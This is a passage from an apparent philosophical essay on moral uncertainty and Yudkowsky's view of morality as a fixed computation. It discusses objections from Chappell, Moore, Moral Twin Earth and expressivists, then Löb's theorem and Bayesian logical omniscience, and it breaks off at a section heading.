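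The puzzle also has a moral version. Let A* be a computation that agrees with A about every case Ingrid has ever considered but, unlike A, permits eating octopus. Her past judgments fit A and A* equally well. Hambly and Yeo mention a similar problem for causal theories of meaning in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*. A cat on a dark night might trigger the mental representation of a dog, yet we assume that the representation refers only to dogs.

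If Kripke's puzzle showed that "wrong" names nothing definite, it would show the same about "plus", so the comparison between morality and arithmetic would still hold. But we can answer the sceptic better in arithmetic than in ethics. Kripke's rival rule, quus, is needlessly complicated, so a preference for simple rules favours plus. That preference is less useful in ethics if, as Yudkowsky believes, the moral computation is extremely complicated anyway.

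People also build calculators to answer mathematical questions, and this purpose gives us a standard by which 1,959 is the wrong answer to 19 × 103. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that only natural selection "designed" humans, and it did so to make more copies of their genes. Few people would use that purpose as the standard for whether Bob has made a moral mistake.

There might not be a separate moral computation to find. Another reader described a program that prints the whole numbers by adding 1 each time. It prints all the primes, but no part of it is specific to primes. Moral judgments might similarly be some of the outputs of a general system for forming preferences.

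A neuroscientist looking for Ingrid's values would have to decide where in her thinking to look. Some research suggests that brains represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) that identifying a person's values with either representation is incomplete, because humans and other animals can locate reward in another place too.

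### Should a finding about brains change a moral credence?

The psychologist's finding lowered Ingrid's credence by 0.12 without giving her any new reason to think eating octopus is acceptable. Hambly and Yeo argue that this kind of inference does not justify its conclusion. They examine arguments that start from a metasemantic theory, a theory of what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another.

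Their main example is the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory. Boyd holds that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it in a way that tends to make what we say with it more accurate over time. Suppose the property that regulates our use of "right" in this way is maximizing the satisfaction of people's desires. Then "this act is right" is true if and only if the act has that property, so an act is right if and only if it maximizes the satisfaction of desires. The argument derives a complete theory of right action from facts about how people use a word.

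Hambly and Yeo have three objections. One is based on people's disposition not to accept that a property makes a moral difference until they have checked, for example by thinking about particular cases. A theory of what moral words refer to should respect this disposition, so we have a reason to distrust any argument that skips the check.

They also think the argument is circular if we accept the metasemantic theory because it fits moral judgments we assumed were true. They compare this to a zoo visitor who sees what look like zebras, infers that they are zebras, and then infers that they are not mules painted to look like zebras. The visitor needed an independent reason to rule out painted mules before concluding that the animals were zebras.

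Finally, they argue that the metasemantic theory is unnecessary. If our moral judgments support the conclusion, they do so directly, and would do so even if the theory were false.

These are objections to a way of justifying moral beliefs, so facts about Ingrid's psychology could still determine what "wrong" names. But the objections suggest that she should not lower her credence to 0.36 only because the psychologist says her reactions fit B. She should also ask whether the things B ignores matter.

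Yudkowsky's account partly allows for this, because his computation includes the arguments that would sway Ingrid. Hambly and Yeo make a similar allowance for moral functionalism. One version takes the role of "right" from people's current moral opinions, and another from the opinions they would hold after debate and critical reflection. They say the reflective version may avoid the objections about checking and circularity, but not the one about the detour. However, if Ingrid has to reflect on what matters to learn what "wrong" names, her reference uncertainty is no longer purely empirical.

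### How Ord's question Q_P arises

In the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Ord asked Yudkowsky to state his view more exactly. On this view, when a person P says "I should do X", P means that X answers a certain question, Q_P. Ord asked how Q_P is generated and whether it must be specified for a particular time. If P's preferences change, he asked, did P mean different things by "should" before and after the change, or was P mistaken at one of those times? He also asked about the case where P's preferences change only because P acquires better information.

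Yudkowsky answered that "generated" could mean several things. P's evolved psychology and cultural history caused Q_P. An AI system could obtain a copy of Q_P by examining P's brain. And P would justify any particular guess about what is good by appealing to Q_P itself.

He regards Q_P as an initial state that includes a specification of how it changes. He calls the result of working out those changes EV_Q_P, where EV stands for "extrapolated volition". On this account, it matters how P's preferences changed, not when. If they changed in a way that Q_P or EV_Q_P allows, P has made moral progress and stays in the same moral frame of reference. If a hostile AI reprogrammed P's brain, P would have left that frame, as someone who took the pill would.

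Ord then described a harder case. Suppose P's question changes twice. The second question is acceptable by the standard of the first, and the third by the standard of the second, but the third is not acceptable by the standard of the first. Have two good changes added up to a bad one? Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress", and said that some aspects of our civilization might well horrify the ancient Greeks. On his answer, it is enough that each new question is acceptable by the standard of the one it replaces. Someone else could insist that every later question must also be acceptable by the standard of the original, and it is hard to see what a scan of P's brain could reveal that would settle the disagreement.

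Yudkowsky says that EV_Q_P comes from P's psychology and cultural history, and from a way of extrapolating P's responses to moral arguments, which someone has to choose. He accepts that people could challenge this choice on moral grounds. So two people could know everything about P's brain and still disagree about what P's "should" refers to, and their disagreement would be at least partly moral.

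### Enamuh and Meta-Enamuh

Yudkowsky invented the word "Enamuh" for a computation that Bob and Sally are arguing about. Bob says it outputs "Cut the blue wire", and Sally says it outputs "Cut the brown wire". As in a dispute about fairness, they might have misapplied the rules, gotten the facts wrong, or used one word for different computations. If their computations differ only in the sixth decimal place and output the same wire, Bob and Sally can ignore the difference.

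There could also be another computation, Meta-Enamuh, whose output is Enamuh. Bob or Sally could be wrong about Meta-Enamuh in all the same ways. This could start a regress, because something would then have to specify Meta-Enamuh, and something else would have to specify that. Yudkowsky replies that morality specifies its own changes, so it is not a guess at the output of some outside source.

His answer works as a reply to someone who asks which higher standard people should use to revise their morality. Suppose Ingrid wonders whether to give up A for B. If her starting point already includes criteria for choosing, she can work out which one they favour without needing a higher computation. Her 0.7 is then a credence about the output of a larger computation that contains A, B and those criteria. In that case, some of what looked like reference uncertainty was output uncertainty.

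But Yudkowsky's answer does not explain what makes it true that Ingrid has this starting point and not another. Two computations with different rules for revising themselves could both fit everything she has thought so far. A self-modifying program has a definite result because someone loaded a particular program, in a language with rules for what each instruction does. Nobody has specified such a language for reading Ingrid's brain.

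Yudkowsky recognized part of this problem. He told another commenter that we must start from Q_P when defining EV_Q_P, and define each function before using it. If an idealized process defines what counts as ideal, he said, we need some non-ideal definition to begin with, "or the recursion has no foundation". For Ingrid, that foundation would have to be her current brain state and some way of interpreting it, and Chappell's objection applies to the interpretation.

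So reference uncertainty is of more than one kind. Ingrid could reduce some of it by learning about her psychology, but she would also need a theory of which psychological facts determine what her words mean. When she has to decide which influences on her values to accept, her uncertainty is moral. It is also logical if her starting point implies the answer. If nothing determines her starting point, part of what she calls uncertainty is not ignorance of any fact.

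### Learning about one's values from rewards

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell treat uncertainty about one's own values much more like ordinary empirical uncertainty. They observe that people often say they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they tried it. They take this as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values and can revise them. They propose that the evidence for these beliefs comes from reward signals in the brain, such as enjoyment and disgust.

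In their example, a person tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers their estimate of how good escamoles are. Hearing that escamoles are healthy raises the estimate again, without any new reward signal, because the person already believes that health is valuable. Finally, the person reflects that they have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouth. This makes the disgust weaker evidence about their values, so they partly reverse the reduction it caused. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If you learn that a sprinkler was on, a wet pavement becomes weaker evidence that it rained.

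In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell define a person's values as whatever the person's beliefs about their values are about. Harry Potter does not exist, but people can be right or wrong about him, and the books and films are much easier to summarize with the concept of a single boy who appears throughout. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell think that a person's values are real to the extent that we can summarize the person's reward signals compactly by treating them as the product of a consistent set of values. They accept that whether reward signals can be summarized this way is an empirical question, and that a sceptic about values would be right if they could not.

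This gives one possible answer to Ord's question about dates. Rats that dislike salt start to like it when they are starved of it. We could say that the rats' values changed, or that they valued a stable internal state all along. One author replied that the better description is whichever one summarizes the rewards more compactly. The same test would favour A over A* if A* is A with an arbitrary exception for octopuses. But the length of a description depends on the language we write it in, so compactness may not always settle which description is better.

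One of the authors also argued that complete knowledge of the physical world might not remove all uncertainty about a person's values. He compared values to temperature in a simple statistical model of a gas, where the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knew every particle's velocity could estimate the temperature very precisely, but not with certainty. In Pomerance's contest problem, by contrast, enough division removes all doubt about whether 8,051 is prime.

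Wentworth and Lorell think people can recognize unreliable rewards. If half of a television screen turns blue, we assume the television is broken, and someone who feels a rush from a drug can similarly conclude that the drug has interfered with their reward signals. But a commenter pointed out that some people who take a drug say they like and value it. These people could have the same reward signals as someone who thinks the drug is interfering with theirs. Yudkowsky regards the decision to discount a drug's effects as a moral judgment, and the commenter's example supports this view.

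Another commenter questioned whether reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values. They described a sadist who enjoys hurting people but does not endorse it and avoids doing it. Intuitively, the sadist's unwillingness reflects their values better than the pleasure does. Wentworth and Lorell could say that something other than the sadist's values explains the pleasure, as with the disgust at eating insects. But the sadist would need some reason to believe this apart from disapproving of the pleasure.

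In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that we cannot define goodness as human values, because nobody gets to choose the definitions of common words. We have to look at how people use the words, where the concepts come from and what images they bring to mind, and he finds that "goodness" and "human values" do not match. If he is right, a psychologist could discover everything Ingrid values and still not know which computation her moral words name.

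One commenter objected that people would have much less empathy if earlier generations had not indoctrinated them into goodness. Wentworth replied that something is part of a person's values once it triggers feelings such as yearning, even if culture helped put it there. By this standard, the influence of Bob's Christian upbringing on his view of abortion might have become part of his values, whereas Yudkowsky counts it as an error. Bob could therefore have different values under the two accounts, even if everyone agreed about how his upbringing had affected him.

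## Whether someone who knew every fact and every theorem could still be morally mistaken

Suppose Ingrid knew every empirical fact, including the facts about her own brain, and was logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of her beliefs. Suppose too that the facts about her brain singled out one computation as the one she means by "wrong". On Yudkowsky's account, she could not then be mistaken about whether eating octopus is wrong, because she would know which computation she meant, which facts to feed into it and what it output.

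Many philosophers think that someone who knew every fact and every theorem could still be morally mistaken. If they are right, some moral ignorance is neither empirical nor logical, and moral words do not refer to the kind of computation Yudkowsky describes.

### Bob and Jane

Chappell pressed this objection in a 2011 LessWrong discussion about what Yudkowsky's view was. The site collects his comments in *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*. One reader had complained that Chappell's summary of the view left out the computation. People who cannot work out the output of their own morality can be wrong about it, so the view seems to allow for moral error. Chappell answered that this was "an improvement in degree and not in kind". He thought a mistake about the output of one's computation was like a mistake about how to get something one wants. Logically omniscient agents would not make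 such mistakes, so the view gave them no way to disagree about fundamental moral questions.

Suppose Bob condemns abortion, Jane defends it, and neither would give way whatever else they learned. Yudkowsky holds that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be mistaken about it. If Bob and Jane knew every fact and every theorem, and "wrong" referred to the same computation for both of them, they could both see its output and would agree. If it referred to different computations, each would be right about their own, and they would have nothing to disagree about. Chappell compares this second case to one person saying "I am tall" and another replying "No, I am not tall!" He thinks it obvious that Bob and Jane really disagree, and that a theory of morality has to make sense of this.

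Chappell also objected that the view makes people infallible in a peculiar way. Ingrid may not know what her fundamental values are, but she can know without investigation that they are right, because they determine what "right" refers to. A reader replied that this amounts only to knowing that she carries out some computation rather than none. Chappell answered that people don't ordinarily take themselves to know even that their fundamental values are right. A slaveholder might wonder whether his values would still be rotten after he had heard every argument that could move him. Yudkowsky's account implies that he could rule this out before hearing any of them.

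### Whether anyone needs this kind of disagreement

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about metaethics, asked Chappell why it must be possible for logically omniscient agents to disagree. Chappell offered Moore's argument about definitions of "good", but said the intuition was probably more basic than any argument for it. He thought the possibility of fundamental disagreement and error was part of what people mean when they say morality is objective.

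Another reader doubted the intuition itself. We are used to intelligent people disagreeing about abortion, but this proves little, because intelligent people make mistakes. Chappell's example assumes the people are omniscient, and the reader said Chappell had not shown that they would still disagree. This is a fair criticism, since we have never observed omniscient people.

Arithmetic also lacks the feature Chappell demands, since two logically omniscient people could not disagree about whether 8,051 is prime. Nobody thinks this makes arithmetic less objective. But Yudkowsky's morality depends on who is speaking in a way that arithmetic does not. Bob and Jane agree about 8,051 because they mean the same thing by "prime", whereas on Yudkowsky's account they might know everything and still use "wrong" for different computations.

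Some of the readers were content to do without an objective standard of this kind. One said it was good enough for him if nearly all sane human beings shared certain moral standards, because moral arguments would then work among them as we want them to. He didn't think it would matter if aliens who valued eating babies disagreed. Another said he would be happy with an AI system that correctly followed his values, whether or not they were "right" by some further criterion. But being able to live with a theory doesn't show that it describes what people mean. Chappell compared saying that morality exists "as a computation" to saying that the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother", and he advised anyone who doubts that objective morality exists to become an error theorist.

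Wei Dai was not convinced by either side. He accepted that "pain is morally bad" looks like a fact that does not depend on anyone's mind, but he saw too few such facts to build an ethical system from. They don't determine exactly what counts as pain, how to weigh one person's pain against many people's annoyance, or how to treat identical copies of a person. A commenter pointed out that the usual axioms for whole numbers also leave some questions undecided, yet people still think they describe a definite structure. Wei Dai replied that almost everyone accepts those axioms, and that he would expect more of that kind of agreement in ethics if there were an objective morality. This is evidence against the realism that Chappell's objection seems to require, but Wei Dai did not side fully with Yudkowsky either. He said he could and did question whether even his own extrapolated values were on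 the right track.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that "good" cannot mean the same as "pleasant". If it did, asking whether pleasant things are good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and it isn't. Moore thought the same was true of any other natural property proposed as the meaning of "good". Chappell applies the argument to Yudkowsky's proposal, saying that a person can agree that an act is the output of their own idealized computation and still sensibly ask whether it is good.

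In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky answers that the question only seems open because nobody can write the computation down. In programming, a pointer is a label that a computer uses to find something. Yudkowsky thinks "that big function" and "right" are like two pointers to the same place. Whether they match seems like a real question when we have only the labels. If someone knew enough to replace each label with what it stands for, the result would be an enormous sentence of the form "A = A".

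This explains how a question can seem open when its answer is trivial. A schoolboy who has not tried dividing by 83 can sensibly ask whether 8,051 is the same number as 83 × 97, even though both expressions name one number. Philosophers have used the discovery that water is H₂O to make a similar reply to Moore.

But the reply works for any definition. Someone who thinks "good" means "pleasant" could also say that the two words point to the same thing and that we have not looked closely enough. So the reply shows that Yudkowsky's identification could be true even though it seems open to question, but it gives no reason to think it is true.

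The omniscient Ingrid could provide a better test. She can see the whole computation and that eating octopus fails it. Yudkowsky would expect her to find the question "But is it wrong?" as empty as "Does 4 equal 4?", while Moore would expect her to find it as open as before. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane goes further than Moore, arguing that any fact leaves open the question of what to do. Nobody can run the test, so people can only guess what Ingrid would find.

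Yudkowsky has another argument against people who suspect that morality might be entirely different from anything they value. He asks how they know that morality isn't "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". Anyone who rejects this rule shows that they already know something about morality. This is a good reply to someone who claims to know nothing about what is right. But Chappell does not claim that, and he could reject Emperor Ming's authority while doubting that his own values are right in every respect.

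### Moral Twin Earth and the paperclip maximizer

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment against theories like Boyd's, on which a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. People there use "water" to refer to XYZ, so they would not be disagreeing with us if they said "Water is not H₂O".

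On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act, to blame each other and to settle what they owe one another. But suppose our use of the words responds to the consequences of actions, and theirs responds to whether actions respect certain duties. If they say some act is wrong and we say it isn't, Horgan and Timmons think we would be disagreeing, unlike in the case of water, but Boyd's theory implies we would be talking about different properties.

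The same case is a problem for Yudkowsky. Suppose Ingrid and her counterpart on Moral Twin Earth are both omniscient, but Ingrid uses "wrong" to refer to computation A and her twin uses it to refer to B, which gives animals only indirect weight. Eating octopus is wrong by A and permissible by B. On Yudkowsky's account, both speak truly when Ingrid says that eating octopus is wrong and her twin says that it isn't. They want different things and might fight over whether to eat the octopus, but neither has a false belief.

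Yudkowsky could say that this seems odd because we imagine the twins as people. He thinks that humans are alike enough that most of their moral disputes are about a shared question, and he warns against telling another person that "we are only different optimization processes". He even thinks that a psychopath shares our question if the psychopath, once fully informed, would choose to take a pill that cured the condition. So we can reasonably assume that people who argue about octopuses disagree. But Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the twins use their words in response to different things, and many people still have the intuition that the twins disagree.

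Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, suggests the opposite conclusion. The machine could know every fact and every theorem and still be indifferent to a child on a railway track, and it is hard to see what it would be mistaken about. Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do not disagree with each other, and that no moral argument would move a mind like theirs. He makes the same point about the species that makes prime heaps of pebbles. A human who scatters a heap of three pebbles is not denying that three is prime.

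The two cases differ in how the parties use moral words. The twins blame people, feel guilt and give one another reasons, whereas the machine only makes paperclips. *Alienation and meta-ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether what a person should do could be alien to everything they value. A commenter on the post called the machine Clippy and suggested that its position seems less different from ours if it has a moral theory. We could then ask it whether it would want to be in pain. The commenter also noted that agreeing that Clippy should make paperclips feels very different from agreeing that it wants to.

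So whether people see a disagreement seems to depend on what someone uses a word for, as well as on which computation the person runs. This counts against Yudkowsky's account of what moral words mean, but it does not show that the twins' dispute has a right answer. A realist who thinks there is one has to explain how both twins refer to the same moral property when they apply the word in response to different things.

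### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky thought many of his readers misunderstood him because they confused trusting particular arguments with trusting oneself. In 2008 he used a theorem of mathematical logic to distinguish the two.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As far as anyone knows, everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky compares it with two other systems. PA+1 adds to PA the principle that whatever PA proves is true, which lets it prove some truths about numbers that PA cannot. Self-PA instead adds to PA the principle that whatever Self-PA itself proves is true. This makes Self-PA inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that 1 = 2.

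The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to systems with enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. It states that if such a system can prove "If P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that assumes all its own proofs are correct can prove this conditional for every P, including "1 = 2", so it can prove that 1 = 2.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P." It goes like this:

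1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove "If L is provable, then P".
2. The system can also check the proof of L, so it can prove "L is provable". Putting these together, it can prove P.
3. By assumption, the system accepts that P is true if it can prove P. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then P. But this is what L states, so they amount to a proof of L.
5. Since L is provable, P follows.

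The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it ends up proving P.

Yudkowsky thinks that people should reason about morality the way PA proves claims about numbers, from axioms that do not mention its own reliability. Similarly, an argument that hatred leads people to hurt themselves in order to hurt others can change someone's mind about revenge without using "my morality says so" as a premise. Someone who decided in advance that whatever they concluded would be right because they concluded it would be like Self-PA, and like the calculator that computes what its own output will be.

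For the same reason, Yudkowsky refuses to call his standard "human-right". He does not think that a conclusion is right because it is human, or that a set of values is right because it is consistent and approves of itself. He compares such consistency to agreement between street maps. If five people survey a city, their maps should roughly agree. But someone at home with the blinds closed can draw a map from imagination and make four copies, and all five will agree perfectly without being accurate.

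The theorem does show that self-trust can be disastrous even in a system whose axioms are all true, if the trust takes the form of a blanket principle. What follows for ethics is less clear. Ingrid's moral thinking is not a set of axioms with exact rules of proof, and she can have inconsistent opinions without believing everything. The theorem also does not count against systems that cannot prove their own reliability, such as PA, which mathematicians use anyway. Yudkowsky himself allowed that the theorem might not apply directly to such questions.

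It also doesn't rule out confidence that falls short of proof. Ingrid might think her moral judgments would probably be better after a year of reflection. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes computer scientist Paul Christiano's approach to a related problem. An AI system building a successor as capable as itself would need to trust the successor's mathematics, but mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. Christiano's approach uses probabilities, which suggests that someone who is less than certain may be able to trust themselves more safely.

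The theorem does not resolve Chappell's objection either. Several readers said they understood the difference between trusting an argument and trusting oneself, but still thought Yudkowsky's account was a form of relativism. They worried that what "right" refers to depends on the speaker's brain. Ingrid can reject "It's right because I concluded it" as an argument, but if her values fix what "right" refers to, she still cannot be wrong once she has worked everything out. The comparison with PA even gives Chappell's view some support. Gödel proved that if PA is consistent, some truths about numbers are not provable in it, so truth can go beyond what a given framework can justify. Chappell thinks moral truth goes beyond a person's moral framework in a similar way.

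### Moral truths that logic does not yield

A non-naturalist realist thinks the omniscient Ingrid could still be ignorant of a further kind of truth. She knows that octopuses feel pain and that A condemns eating them, but she might not know whether the octopus's pain is a reason not to eat it, or how strong a reason. These truths would be substantive, meaning that they do not follow from logic and the definitions of words. Observation would not establish them either.

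Chappell says that non-naturalists justify moral claims by pointing to ordinary facts rather than mysterious properties. Asked why someone ought to give to charity, he would say, for example, that a $500 donation could save a life. In his view, only the further fact that this justifies giving is non-natural. His opponent asked why saving a life for $500 is a justification when saving a mosquito for $2,000 is not, and answered that the people talking have the goal of saving human lives. Chappell replied that one could give a general moral theory, for example that saving a life produces more happiness, but that explanations eventually run out. At that point, a non-naturalist might say that it is a brute fact that happiness is good.

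On this account, moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which ordinary facts matter and how much. The account fits Alice's uncertainty about whether to spend £20 on a meal or on bed nets, and it explains how Bob and Jane could disagree after learning everything else. It also allows Ingrid and her twin to disagree, if they are both trying to describe the same reasons.

This view makes it hard to explain how anyone learns these truths. Chappell accepts that there are brute facts about what is reasonable, but argues that everyone needs some. His example is a "counterinductivist", who expects the future to be unlike the past. Such a person could follow the rules of probability perfectly and still be unreasonable. Yudkowsky agrees that such a person is wrong, and imagines counterinductivists defending their method on the grounds that it has never worked before. He also accepts that people cannot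 justify their trust in induction without using induction.

The parallel is imperfect, because the counterinductivist will make false predictions. One of Chappell's critics imagined an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, except for the 137th. This agent need not make any false predictions, and being told that the omission is arbitrary would not help it achieve its goals. Chappell says it could still be irrational in the ordinary sense of the word, which expresses criticism, as "foolish" does. The critic could not see what use this concept had, and Chappell replied that he could not help anyone who lacked it. If Chappell is right, moral uncertainty is more like a mathematician's doubt about whether to accept a new axiom than like doubt about whether a number is prime.

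### Moral certainty for expressivists

Expressivists can easily explain why Ingrid and her twin disagree. Ingrid disapproves of eating octopus and her twin doesn't, and these attitudes clash whatever computations their brains perform. But expressivists have trouble explaining what moral uncertainty is.

Even if judging something wrong means disapproving of it, being unsure whether it is wrong can't mean disapproving of it weakly. Ingrid might be certain that jumping a queue is slightly wrong, but have a credence of only 0.48 that eating octopus is seriously wrong. The philosopher Michael Smith generalized this problem in 2002. Moral judgments vary in how confident people are of them, how important they take the matter to be, and how stable the judgments are as people learn more. Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. If an expressivist uses the strength of a desire to explain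 importance, nothing is left to explain confidence.

James Lenman and Michael Ridge separately replied that moral judgments consist partly of beliefs. On Ridge's version, roughly, someone who judges an act wrong disapproves of whatever a certain kind of ideal adviser would reject, and believes that the adviser would reject this act. Confidence in the moral judgment is confidence in this belief. This brings expressivism close to Yudkowsky's account, because moral uncertainty becomes uncertainty about the result of an idealized process.

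Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued in 2009 that these replies fail, partly because people can be unsure about fundamental moral claims, including whether acts that the adviser would reject are wrong. Ridge's version leaves no belief whose strength could represent that doubt. Chappell similarly objects that Yudkowsky leaves no room for doubting one's own idealized values.

Andrew Sepielli proposed a different solution, using an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls "being for". On Schroeder's account, to think stealing is wrong is to be for blaming people who steal. Sepielli suggested that how strongly Ingrid is for blaming octopus-eaters could represent her confidence, and how much blame she is for could represent how wrong she thinks it is. This supplies the missing dimension. Bykvist and Olson objected in turn that credences have a maximum, which is certainty, and should obey the laws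 of probability, and an expressivist would have to explain why being for something should have a maximum or obey those laws.

### Gloor's argument about confident realists

Lukas Gloor, who has defended moral anti-realism in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that moral uncertainty is awkward for realists too. On a realist view, a morally uncertain person has an unclear grasp of a moral reality that does not depend on them. Gloor asks how that person can then be confident that this reality exists. He concludes that anyone who is morally uncertain should either be unsure about realism or reject it.

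A realist might answer that some moral truths are self-evident, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. Gloor accepts that nearly everyone agrees with such claims, but he thinks they are poor evidence that there are also facts about the questions that divide people, such as how to value creating additional happy lives. The realist might reply that those facts could be forever unknowable. Gloor finds this idea unintelligible, because he does not see what would make an unknowable fact a moral one.

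Gloor takes more seriously the reply that people can know something is there before they see it clearly. Someone who sees a big grey animal behind the bushes can be sure it is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Similarly, people knew that 2²⁵¹ − 1 had smaller factors long before they found them all. Gloor answers that moral philosophers lack the agreed methods mathematicians have for settling what counts as knowledge. He adds that a prehistoric person who thought of "counting and things related to it" would not have had anything definite in mind about whether this included fractions or geometry. In the same way, he thinks there might be nothing more definite behind the vague outlines that moral realists see. Only an argument that well-informed, careful people would converge on the same moral views could persuade him otherwise, and he thinks no such argument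 succeeds.

His answer is weaker against non-naturalists, who don't have to accept that a lack of agreed methods means a lack of facts. They could also question his claim that unknowable moral facts are unintelligible, since people can understand a question without having a way to answer it. But the lack of agreed methods does make it harder to justify confidence that these facts exist.

One commenter thought Gloor was saying that moral uncertainty requires realism, and objected that it requires only that moral claims express beliefs that could be true or false. A person could be uncertain among several moral theories and include error theory as one of the possibilities. Gloor replied that he had not meant to rule this out. He was criticizing confidence in realism, and he wanted people to say how much of their uncertainty was about whether realism is true.

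Yudkowsky's account avoids much of the tension. Ingrid can be confident that her computation exists without a clear view of an independent moral reality, because her brain makes moral judgments and changes them in response to arguments. Gloor himself suggests that anti-realists could replace some talk of moral uncertainty with talk of uncertainty about one's idealized values. He also warns that a person's values may be under-defined, in which case even an omniscient Ingrid might find no answer about octopuses.

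## Assigning probabilities to moral claims that are necessarily true or necessarily false

Ingrid has a credence of 0.6 that computation A classifies eating octopus as wrong. If A gives an answer about octopuses, it could not have given a different one, so the claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. It is also a mathematical claim, because it is about what a procedure outputs. Standard probability theory requires a credence of 1 in a mathematical claim that can be proved and 0 in one that can be disproved. Ingrid's 0.6 breaks this rule, as does a credence of 0.4 that 8,051 is prime.

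### Why the axioms require logical omniscience

Bayesians, who treat probability theory as a standard for rational belief, want a person's credences to obey three axioms:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. Every logical truth has a credence of 1.
3. If logic rules out two claims being true together, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

Axiom 2 requires certainty about every logical truth, however long its shortest proof is. The other two axioms extend this requirement to everything that follows from what a person believes. A claim p and its denial cannot both be true, and "p or not p" is a logical truth, so the credences in p and not-p must add up to 1. Suppose p entails q. Then p and not-q cannot both be true, so by axiom 3 the credence that one of them is true is P(p) + 1 − P(q). No credence can exceed 1, so P(q) must be at least as large as P(p).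 Someone who is certain of the usual axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including the theorem that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

This person also cannot learn a theorem. Bayesians usually say that someone who learns e should change their credence in any claim h by conditioning, which means replacing P(h) with P(h and e) ÷ P(e). If e is a theorem, P(e) is already 1 and P(h and e) equals P(h), so nothing changes. If e contradicts a theorem, P(e) is 0 and the formula requires dividing by zero. The theory therefore cannot describe what the contestant discovers on trying 83 and finding that it divides the number exactly.

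The usual defence of the axioms appeals to betting. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls credences coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose in every possible state of the world. Someone with a credence of 0.4 that 8,051 is prime would think 40p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is. Because 8,051 is not prime, that ticket loses in every possible state of the world, whereas a similar ticket on rain in Bergen loses only if it stays dry there.

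The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop this theory, raised a problem with it in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox.

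Suppose the prize for naming the digit is £10. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth £1. Computing the digit first guarantees the £10, so it makes sense to pay up to £9 for the computation and to guess if it costs more. But this reasoning assumes a credence of 0.1 in each digit, which is inconsistent with the theory. Someone who followed the theory would already be certain of the digit and would pay nothing to compute it. Savage's worry about paradox is also reasonable, because working out whether a computation is worth its cost requires another computation, which has its own cost.

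Garber thinks it is absurd to treat logical ignorance differently from empirical ignorance. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Necessary truths that are not logical truths

None of this yet applies to ordinary moral claims. "If eating octopus is wrong, then eating octopus is wrong" is a logical truth because every sentence of that form is true. "Torturing children for fun is wrong" may well be necessarily true, but its logical form doesn't guarantee its truth, since "Torturing children for fun is legal" has the same form and is false almost everywhere.

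Someone can be uncertain about a necessary truth without breaking the probability axioms. In the early nineteenth century, for example, John Dalton thought water contained one atom of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen. If it is a necessary truth that water is H₂O, Dalton's belief was necessarily false, but he had not contradicted himself, and nobody could have corrected him by logic alone.

Whether a Bayesian must be certain of the fundamental principles of morality depends on what counts as a possible state of the world. If the states are all the ways things could really have been, water is H₂O in every one of them, and a bet against it is a sure loss. The fundamental principles of morality would also hold in every state, so everyone would have to be certain of them. This would be a poor standard for Dalton's beliefs about water, and it is hard to see why it should suit moral philosophers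 better. If the states are instead all the descriptions that logic permits, eating octopus is wrong in some and permissible in others, and Ingrid can divide her credence among them as she likes.

A person can't assign probabilities to moral claims entirely freely, because those claims have logical consequences. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 that it is wrong to kill any animal capable of suffering for a meal one could easily replace. If she is also certain that octopuses can suffer and that she could easily eat something else, her credence that eating this octopus is wrong has to be at least 0.7. The same holds for the theories to which MacAskill and colleagues assign credences. The probability axioms don't determine how much credence Alice should give to a theory on which people have strong duties to distant strangers, but they require her to be certain of what that theory implies about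 her £20 once she is certain of the relevant facts.

A non-naturalist realist can accept that Ingrid may be unsure of a fundamental moral principle without being incoherent, because on this view the principle doesn't follow from logic.

### What changes if wrongness is an output

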